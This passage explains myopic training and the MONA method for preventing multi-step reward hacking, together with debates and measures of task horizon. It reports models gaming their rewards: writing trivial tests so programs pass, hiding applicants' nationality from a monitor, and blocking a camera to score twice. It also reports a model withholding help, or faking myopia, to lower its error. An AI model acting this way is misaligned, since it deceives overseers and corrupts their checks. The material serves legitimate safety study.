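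A short horizon can also stop an agent from gathering information that would improve its estimates. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward, on two tasks that call for several observations before acting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent that values information had no advantage. With the longer horizon of γ = 0.99, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on the other task.

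Looking further ahead doesn't always help, even on long tasks. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, acts, observes the result and plans again. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Compared with the standard horizon of 6 steps, a horizon of 20 made performance 8.8 to 85.8 per cent worse on three of the four tasks and took more than three times as long to compute.

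More data may not remove this difficulty. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Larger networks didn't solve the problem.

Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to temporal-difference learning, where each estimate depends on the next, so errors build up over a long task. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, in which an agent has to choose the correct one of two actions in every state and returns to the start after a mistake. A standard learner based each estimate on the estimate one step ahead, while another used the estimate 64 steps ahead. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the standard learner's performance fell faster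 than the other's.

Both learners used γ = 1, so neither discounted the distant goal. Shortening the chain of estimates in similar ways also greatly improved results on the robot tasks, without making the agents' objective myopic.

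## When a human judge supplies the foresight

Another way to avoid long chains of estimates is to keep the training objective myopic and have a person look ahead instead. In approval feedback, a judge scores each action based partly on what they expect it to lead to. The agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate score.

The can-collecting robot shows how accurate such a judge has to be. With γ = 0 and no judge, the robot always searches. Suppose a judge increases each action's score by b times the probability that the battery will be high afterwards. On a low battery, recharging scores b. Searching scores 1 + 0.2b, because one search in five ends in a rescue, which also leaves the battery charged. Recharging scores higher if b is more than 1.25. On a high battery, searching scores 2 + 0.8b and waiting scores 0.5 + b, so searching scores higher if b is less than 7.5.

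Any b between 1.25 and 7.5 makes the robot follow the best long-run policy, which earns about 1.67 per step, even though γ is still zero. If b is too low, the robot never recharges and earns 1.5, and if it is too high, the robot waits all day to protect its battery and earns 0.5. Under the best policy, a full battery is worth about 1.67 more than a low one, so the judge could underestimate this difference by almost a quarter, or overestimate it fourfold, and the robot would still follow that policy. Myopia doesn't reduce the robot's earnings here, but only because the judge already knows that a full battery matters, which an agent trained in the ordinary way could have discovered by itself.

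### A person who consults the model

Hubinger thinks how myopia affects a model's capability depends on what the designer is training the model to do. In value learning, a system learns what people want and then acts to bring it about. Its success depends on later results, so he expects myopia to make it much less capable. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help, and he thinks myopia makes this model more capable.

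In a round of amplification, a person receives a hard question, splits it into parts, asks the model some of them, and uses the replies to write an answer. Training then brings the model's own answer to the original question closer to the person's. In the next round, the person consults the improved model and can answer harder questions, which gives the model better answers to imitate. If this works, the model approaches an ideal called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person can consult assistants who are themselves people with assistants of the same kind.

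A model that optimized for low total error over many questions could spoil the process, because its replies affect what the person writes, which the model has to predict. If it replies with a blank, the person has to work alone, and an unaided person is easier to predict than one who draws on the model's replies.

Suppose a helpful reply has an error of 0 and a blank reply has an error of 1. With help, the person writes a long, careful answer, which the model predicts with an error of 3. Without help, the person writes "I don't know", which the model predicts with an error of 0.5. The total error is 3 for the helpful reply and 1.5 for the blank one, so a non-myopic model leaves its reply blank. A myopic model minimizes only its error on the present reply, so it helps. The non-myopic solution has the lower total error, but it leaves the person with a worse answer and stops later rounds from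 improving.

In Hubinger's version, training measures only how far the model's answer is from the person's. Nobody judges whether the answer would have good effects, so training rewards a manipulative answer only if the person would have written it too. He warns that a capable model might only pretend to be myopic unless something guarantees that it is.

A critic in another discussion doubted that such a model is natural. An imitator of a planner must be able to plan, and the critic thought it would very probably come to pursue distant results itself. Hubinger agreed that this might happen by default, but didn't think it had to. He thought the hardest part was getting training to produce an imitator that doesn't pursue distant results itself.

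### How MONA scores a step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed approval feedback into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

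r(s, a) + the discounted sum of all later rewards

while MONA trains it to maximize

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The training program cuts each recorded episode into single steps and treats each step as a complete episode, so a later reward can't reinforce the step that set it up.

The judge may be a person, a team of experts or a model trained on people's judgments, and may spend a long time on each score. The main restriction is that the score mustn't depend on what actually happened after the action. Otherwise, the later reward would affect the earlier step.

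Farquhar's team prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state and the current scores, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by making the judge overrate its current action. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that already has a long-term goal for some other reason may still pursue it.

A further proof shows that if the approval is the true value of the next state under the best policy, the agent learns an optimal policy. Another shows that if the approval is the value under the judge's own policy, the agent earns at least as much as the judge would. Suppose the robot's judge would always search and has never thought of recharging. Under that policy, a full battery is worth 2.5 points more than a low one over the long run. A judge who estimates this correctly sets b to 2.5, so the robot recharges and earns more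 than the judge would, whereas a robot that imitated the judge would never recharge.

### Three tasks that reward the wrong thing

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. Both training methods used the same scores. The researchers told Gemini to program badly, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

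The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score, so a model trained on the total could give up all of it, about 0.1, to gain up to 1 on the program. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged.

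This model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and kept improving. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Filan asked David Lindner of the MONA team why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since they are easy to write and technically correct. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. If they did, he would expect trivial and thorough tests to score about the same, and the model to avoid trivial ones because of its initial tendencies. The outcome would then depend on inductive bias, as it does for the two stamp collectors.

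In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's income and expenses predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. The reward was +1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

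The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the model trained in the ordinary way scored well above that. The monitor almost never penalized either model's summaries, and the average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ordinarily trained model had learned to pass on the nationality in a hidden form. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same correct decision, this model's reward fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so only the MONA model did the task properly, despite its lower measured reward.

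The monitor's penalty seems to have done little to make the model conceal nationality. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still concealed it. The team suspects the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

These two tasks are weak tests of whether a judge can replace foresight, because each has only two steps and the first needs little planning. MONA gave the model no reward for writing a summary that would help with the decision. Lindner thinks the summaries were useful anyway because an application contained only five to ten relevant facts, and the model could repeat nearly all of them.

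The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes more steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can also block the camera with one box and then push both in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera earns nearly twice as much as doing the task as intended. The researchers based the judge's approval on the value of each state under a policy that does the task as intended.

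The agent didn't learn the hack with a horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. Another experiment started with an agent that always hacked. Training with MONA stopped the hacking in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

The team also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it usually did the task without hacking. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very inaccurate approval. In this task, the agent avoided hacking mainly because its horizon was short, and the judge's approval mainly made it competent.

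### Ngo's objections and Shah's reply

Five years before the MONA paper, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes the supervisor's work much harder without a clear benefit to safety. If an agent sends an email, for example, a supervisor in ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the agent if it shows that the email worked. In myopic training, the supervisor has to know whether the email is good when the agent sends it. Similarly, designers can train a Go program in the ordinary way with only a rule for who won, but myopic training would require a judge who understands the merits of every move. Ngo thought that needing such a judge might have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by years or decades.

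He also argued that the two kinds of training can reward the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An agent trained to maximize later rewards too will choose the same actions if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the approval is 5 now, the highest approval in the next state is 4, and γ is 0.9. The reward is then 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, and gets 5 again.

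If the approval measures an action's long-term value, both agents do well by estimating that value. Either may learn to do so by working out the consequences of its actions. Training a model to predict a judge's opinion of those consequences could therefore teach it long-term planning, even with γ = 0.

In another of Ngo's examples, a myopic agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the judge has to predict the rest of the book, and might find the predicted propaganda persuasive. If so, the judge gives the paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces the planning behind it.

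A judge who couldn't predict the book in such detail would be safe from the propaganda. But Ngo thought a judge would need to predict details to train an agent for complex work. A judge training an agent to build a rocket, for instance, has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

Rohin Shah, who later became the MONA paper's senior author, accepted much of this. He agreed that giving approval is harder when people could specify the right reward, and that myopic training needn't produce a model that thinks myopically. His main argument for using approval was that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour worthwhile, while small errors in approval probably won't. He mentioned an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its automatic reward function rewarded circling, which a person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of.

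The same error can matter more in a reward function than in a judge's rating, because a far-sighted agent adds up discounted rewards over many steps. Suppose a reward function gives 0.1 too much for every step an agent spends in some state. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 extra points, so a far-sighted agent might give up almost 10 points to get there. If a judge overrates an action by 0.1, a myopic agent will wrongly prefer it only to alternatives that are less than 0.1 better.

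But if the judge works out approval by adding up the same faulty rewards in advance, the judge overrates the first step towards that state by almost 10 points, and the myopic agent takes that step. Ngo made this objection using the example of an agent that collects berries. If the judge approves of whatever will lead to more berries, the agent learns to gain power over its surroundings, as it would if each berry earned a reward.

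Shah answered that the judge would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo replied that a supervisor who could notice this could also give the agent a low reward. Another participant, Alex Turner, thought approval might still be safer, because many separate judgments would have to favour the steps of a dangerous plan. Ngo didn't consider the judgments separate, since the judge would base all of them on the same expected outcome.

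Ngo and Shah agreed that they disagreed mainly about whether people can approve of actions without estimating how good the results will be. Shah thought they could, at least when the judge is more capable than the agent. The judge could be a person with a lot of help, as in amplification, who is too slow to do the work but able to check it. He also noted that when an action's effects will take a century to appear, somebody has to predict them. He preferred that a person do it, because nobody could trust the agent to choose what people would consider good.

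Hubinger thought the novel example didn't apply to amplification by imitation, in which nobody scores an answer by its predicted effects. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that a model trained that way could compete with other methods.

### When results influence the approval

Shah suggested that a judge could watch a whole episode before scoring each action. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would make the judge's work easier. But if an agent's first nine actions trick the judge into thinking the tenth state is good, the judge may then approve all nine.

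Hacking returned under a similar arrangement in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. They scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision was correct. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to write summaries that influenced the decision according to nationality.

The team rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the judge imagines finishing the task personally and approves only of steps that would help. This rules out any plan that the judge couldn't carry out. The team usually prefer a judge who predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Running a simulation to see what happens is riskier, especially if the agent itself takes the later steps. If the judge plays out every episode in the real environment and approves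 according to the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

A judge who is better at prediction can also be more dangerous. The loan experiment's designers might ask a prediction market how much reward each summary would earn. A trader who noticed the nationality hidden in a summary would bet on a high reward, and the designers would approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

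Filan pointed out that a judge who doesn't foresee the high reward gives the agent no encouragement, and neither does a judge who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it. The danger comes from a judge who foresees only the reward. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

Lindner also accepted Ngo's point that a manipulative plan could earn the highest possible approval. He thinks training is unlikely to find such a plan, because its early steps would usually look odd to the judge and score lower than ordinary work. Filan's counterexample was an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. A careless judge might approve because they expect to like the result, which would encourage the agent to make a stronger version. Lindner couldn't rule this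 out, and said it depended on how often a step that looks good now also happens to set up a later hack.

### Learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation, which real designers couldn't make. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculation with a learned judge made of two simple classifiers. For each action, one classifier estimates the probability that the agent is doing the task as intended, and the other estimates the probability that it is hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

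| Training | Hacks the task | Does it as intended | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its reported results but aren't an independent replication. The last row is Heath's own result, from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the original agents.

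Heath acknowledges that the learned judge may have prevented hacking only because it was too weak to teach the agent anything. The agent failed at the task nearly nine times in ten, so it had little chance to hack it. Longer training might make the agent more competent or bring the hacking back. Most of the other settings also had just one run, and Heath didn't test the programming or loan tasks.

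The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from. MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognize the hack, so designers wouldn't have such examples.

### How far the judge can see

How well the judge can foresee the value of a step limits MONA's performance. AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised human experts.

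Filan, who follows computer Go, thought they were too pessimistic about that move, since Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He thought some openings that Go programs have invented were a better example, because a person may need to look ten moves ahead to see why they work. He proposed training a Go program with MONA on a strong amateur's judgment and measuring how far it surpassed its judge.

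Lindner expects a system trained this way to become considerably better than its judge, because people can often recognize good ideas that they wouldn't have had. For example, students he advises sometimes propose research that he thinks is excellent but wouldn't have thought of himself. He doesn't claim that MONA could match what ordinary training might achieve with a perfectly specified reward.

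Designers can reduce how much the judge must foresee by letting the agent optimize over several steps at once. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to make the agent more capable, but also more likely to hack. A longer horizon doesn't improve performance on every task. In one example from Farquhar's team, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that earns −91.

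The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera could take up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without hacking when blocking it required more boxes. Designers usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so the team recommends a cautious estimate.

A single step can also be too long. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognized each of its own tests and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it takes only one step. Lindner recommends using the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a research assistant, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

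The MONA team don't recommend the method for current systems, whose hacks people can probably still detect and correct. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may not understand well enough to judge by their results.

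## Predicting which case a task falls under

A designer choosing a horizon has no established test for predicting which kind of solution training will find or how well it will do the task. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes most explanations of why language models fail outside their training data as stories told afterwards, such as "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut", rather than theories that could have predicted the failure. Still, designers can make a rough prediction from several quantities that they can estimate before training or early in it.

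### How much of the value comes later

If the best myopic policy earns nearly as much as the best policy of any kind, the designer loses little when training finds a myopic one. The can-collecting robot that always searches earns 1.5 per step, 90 per cent of what the best policy earns. For most tasks, though, nobody knows the best policy before training.

Random play gives an estimate with less computation. An agent tries an action, then acts at random until the episode ends, and repeats this many times for each action. The designer can then compare the average immediate reward with the average total reward. If both averages favour the same action in most situations, looking ahead probably matters little.

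Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use random continuations to measure how hard a task is for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, GORP ("Greedy Over Random Policy"), plans an episode one step at a time:

1. It tries every sequence of k actions from the present state.
2. After each sequence, it acts at random to the end of the episode. It does this m times.
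3. It finds the sequence with the highest average total reward.
4. It keeps only the first action of that sequence, moves on one step and starts again.

With A possible actions and T steps in an episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. The effective horizon is

H = the lowest value of k + log_A(m), over all k

where m is the smallest number of continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at that k. The experience needed is then T² × A^H. For example, suppose a task has four actions and 20 steps, and the cheapest way to solve it is with k = 1 and m = 64. Then H = 1 + log₄(64) = 4, and the algorithm needs 102,400 steps. There are more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 actions.

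H is low when random play reveals which action is better. If every good action earns an immediate reward, H hardly depends on the length of the episode. The same is true if the environment gives the total of those rewards at the end, because random play still earns some of them. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never finds it, and H is about equal to the episode's length.

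With k = 1, GORP takes one greedy step on top of random play, but it counts all the reward that follows, so it isn't myopic in the sense of γ = 0. In the prisoner's dilemma against one's own past, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. GORP would therefore cooperate until the last step, while a myopic agent would always defect.

The paper's "effective planning window", W, is closer to a measure of how much foresight a task needs. It is the number of steps a planner has to look ahead if it ignores all later rewards, so a fully myopic agent can solve a task with W = 1. In a 50-step version of the Atari game Freeway, W is 44. Yet an agent can play this version optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterwards, and H is at most 8.1.

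### How well the effective horizon predicted success

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, other simple video games and gridworlds. They recorded every reachable state so they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. They then trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for up to five million steps.

One greedy step on top of random play was already optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, or about two-thirds. PPO was much more likely to succeed on these:

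| One greedy step on top of random play | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| Not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

For both PPO and DQN, the effective horizon correctly predicted success or failure in 86 per cent of tasks. Always predicting success would have been right in 61 per cent of tasks for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN. The 86 per cent figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for the same tasks. Among the tasks that the algorithms solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For predictions from W, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.58.

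The effective horizon predicted less accurately how changing the rewards would affect training time. In the gridworlds, the team added rewards for progress, such as opening a door, without changing the best policy. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For W, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70, so the effective horizon was the better predictor for PPO and W was better for DQN.

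The effective horizon also ignores generalization. In a 30-step version of Pong, it implies that learning should take about 5 billion steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. The researchers suspect that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill, whereas the measure treats every step as a new problem.

In the path-star graph, the error goes the other way, and H makes the task look much easier than it is for a language model. An agent that moves along the connections can try each arm once and see which one ends at the goal, so H is 1. A language model has to name the right arm of a new graph without trying any of them.

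### Extensions to chance and to language agents

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness to the same 155 tasks by giving the environment a 25 per cent probability of repeating the agent's previous action at every step. One greedy step on top of random play was still close to optimal in more than half of the tasks.

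Another version of GORP replaces the averages with a neural network, which can estimate values in states it hasn't visited. This version solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. But the researchers adjusted its search depth and amount of data separately for each task, so the result is better for explaining why deep reinforcement learning succeeds than for predicting whether it will succeed on a new task. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, which is that deep reinforcement learning may approximate a simpler method that assumes a good outcome and infers each action from that assumption.

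A short look-ahead can fail even when a task has a low effective horizon. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, constructs a task with a series of choices between a good action and a decoy. Both lead through k steps without reward, and only the good path gives a reward on the next step. A planner that looks k steps ahead therefore can't tell the two actions apart. With k = 4 and 101 steps in total, it faces 20 such choices and can only guess. Random continuations would reveal the better action, because the good path gives its reward whatever the agent does along the way.

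Estimates of later value are also least reliable where foresight matters most. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, on long tasks for language agents. The critics ranked possible actions less accurately the further a decision was from the final outcome, and their accuracy was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions.

A planner with little data may do better with a shorter horizon, as the bound by Jiang and colleagues shows, so even a good estimate of later value doesn't determine the best horizon. The estimate also doesn't show which solution training will find. Predicting that requires answering four further questions.

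### Whether any training example separates the solutions

If the myopic and non-myopic solutions perform differently on some training examples, the designer should expect the one with the lower loss, provided that there is enough data and training can find it. If they perform the same on all of them, the result depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

A designer could measure the difference by writing a simple program for each solution and running both on a sample of the training data. If that is too hard, the designer could train two small models, using extra examples to push each one towards a different solution, and compare them on the ordinary data. A small sample can miss rare differences. If the solutions differ on one example in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where they differ.

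### Whether the model can detect the boundary

When looking ahead earns reward only up to the end of an episode, it matters whether the model can tell when the episode will end. A model that can tell can learn to be myopic over episodes, while one that can't is more likely to look past the end, like the robot that recharges in the last two steps of its shift.

A designer can train a small classifier to predict the time remaining from the model's input, and another to predict it from the model's internal state. If both fail, the boundary is probably hidden. If they succeed, the information is available, but the model may not use it. The designer can test whether it does by changing the clock in the input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

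### Whether anything selects over a longer span

Processes other than the reward function may help determine which models are kept. A designer can check for this by listing every process that copies, discards or adjusts models, including engineers' comparisons of training runs, and noting the period over which performance is measured in each. If any of these periods is longer than the intended horizon, some non-myopic behaviour is likely, especially if that process compares many models and selects often.

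A designer can check which case a task falls under by running one of Krueger and colleagues' unit tests inside the same training system, with the longer selection process (the outer loop) switched on and then off, and comparing the results. The designer should also check whether a model's outputs affect its own later data, because some Q-learners cooperated without any outer loop.

### Whether a shortcut removes most of the loss

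In the path-star task, a model that guesses evenly among 100 node names has a loss of 4 × ln 100, or about 18.4 nats, on the four nodes after the centre. When the graph has two arms, the shortcut of copying from the list cuts this loss by 96 per cent, to 0.69 nats, without solving the task.

A designer can look for such a shortcut by training a limited model, such as one that isn't given the goal. If its loss is almost as low as an ordinary model's, the limited model has learned a rule that fits most of the training signal. The next step is to check which tokens account for the remaining loss, because an average over many tokens can hide a high loss on one important choice.

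The size of the shortcut isn't enough to predict whether training will miss the non-myopic solution. On ordinary text, a myopic GPT-2 gets about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier states. This leaves only a small part of the signal for anything beyond the simple solution, yet ordinary training still finds some of the remaining benefit.

The two tasks probably differ in whether partial progress lowers the remaining loss. On text, a slightly better stored feature can make a later prediction slightly better. In the path-star task, a model that gets most of the steps right still has to guess. If the loss on new examples stops falling at the important choice but approaches zero elsewhere, the shortcut will probably persist, although the model could still improve suddenly late in training, as in grokking. The designer could also try easier versions of the task.

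### Predictions for four tasks

The prisoner's dilemma has two rows below because adding an outer loop changes the prediction.

| Task | Main considerations | Prediction | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp collector | No training example separates the goals | Inductive bias decides; a hidden clock favours the goal without a time limit | Unknown, because this is a thought experiment |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no outer loop | Defecting always earns more now | Defection | The REINFORCE agent defected, but 10 of 30 Q-learners with an altered start mostly cooperated |
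| Prisoner's dilemma, population-based training | An outer loop compares whole learners | Frequent cooperation | Learners often cooperated when the population was large |
| Path-star graph | Copying removes most of the loss, and partial progress on the rest earns nothing | The model copies and guesses at the centre | Accuracy no better than chance |
| Ordinary text | Most of the benefit needs no preparation, but partial progress counts | Mostly myopic, with some pre-caching | An estimated myopia gap of 0.12 nats per token for the smallest GPT-2 |

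The questions come from these same results, so their agreement with the results is weak evidence that they would work on a new task. Some predictions are also wrong. The Q-learners contradict the prediction of defection, unless the designer takes into account how the learners' past actions affect their data.

The path-star prediction also fails for Noroozizadeh and colleagues' model, which memorized one large graph in advance and learned to name the first node. A designer couldn't have predicted from the training data that the model would form the internal map it used to do this.

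For text, a designer can use the four questions to predict that pre-caching will occur, but not how much. They could not have predicted from the answers that the gap would be much larger for tiny models trained on children's stories than for GPT-2.

A fairer test would use new tasks, such as the proposed stamp-collecting experiment, with the predictions written down before training starts.

### The complexity of a solution inside a network

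For the stamp collector, the prediction depends on a quantity that nobody can yet calculate: how complex each goal is inside a real network. The most developed attempt to measure something like it is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the λ in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it in terms of the volume of parameter space around a solution:

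V(c) ∝ c^λ

Here V(c) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most c higher than the solution's. Making c ten times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^λ, so the volume shrinks less around a simple solution, which has a low λ.

The LLC can differ greatly from the number of parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) studies a small network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r units between them, the network has 200r parameters, and its theoretical LLC is 100r − r²/2. For r = 50, the LLC is 3,750. If every parameter affected the output independently, it would be 5,000, half the number of parameters. The LLC is lower because many pairs of matrices compute the same function.

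For larger networks, researchers estimate the LLC by letting the parameters move randomly around the solution and measuring how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which connects the LLC to description length, uses the estimate

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss holds the parameters in place. If nβ is 10,000 and the loss rises by 0.05 on average, the estimated LLC is 500. The result also depends on how strongly the method pulls the parameters back towards the solution, so researchers need to keep these settings the same when they compare networks.

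According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, the LLC can reveal differences in complexity between models trained in different ways, even when their training losses are similar. It might therefore reveal such a difference between the stamp collectors, whose rewards in training are the same. An experimenter could train one network towards each goal by adding choices between stamps today and stamps tomorrow, then compare their LLCs.

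However, the LLC depends on the training loss, which doesn't distinguish the two goals. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the LLC also depends on how large a neighbourhood the researcher considers. Enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because a neighbourhood's LLC is the lowest value at any point inside it. If one collector's parameters can change gradually into the other's without raising the training loss, a large enough neighbourhood contains both, and they have the same LLC at that size.

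*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a measure that might avoid this problem. It estimates the volume of parameter settings that keep a network's outputs nearly unchanged, instead of those that keep its loss low. If the test inputs included choices between today and tomorrow, each collector would have its own volume. The method also needs relatively few samples and works on networks that haven't reached a minimum of the loss.

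Exact theory covers only much simpler systems. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new upper bound for three-layer networks, partly because an earlier bound was sometimes far from known values. For a large language model, there are only estimates and no exact value to check them against.

These methods also need a trained network to measure. They can compare two existing solutions, but training wouldn't necessarily have found the one with the lower LLC by itself. Measuring the LLC repeatedly during training might give an early warning, and AISI lists using such measurements to predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty as an open problem.
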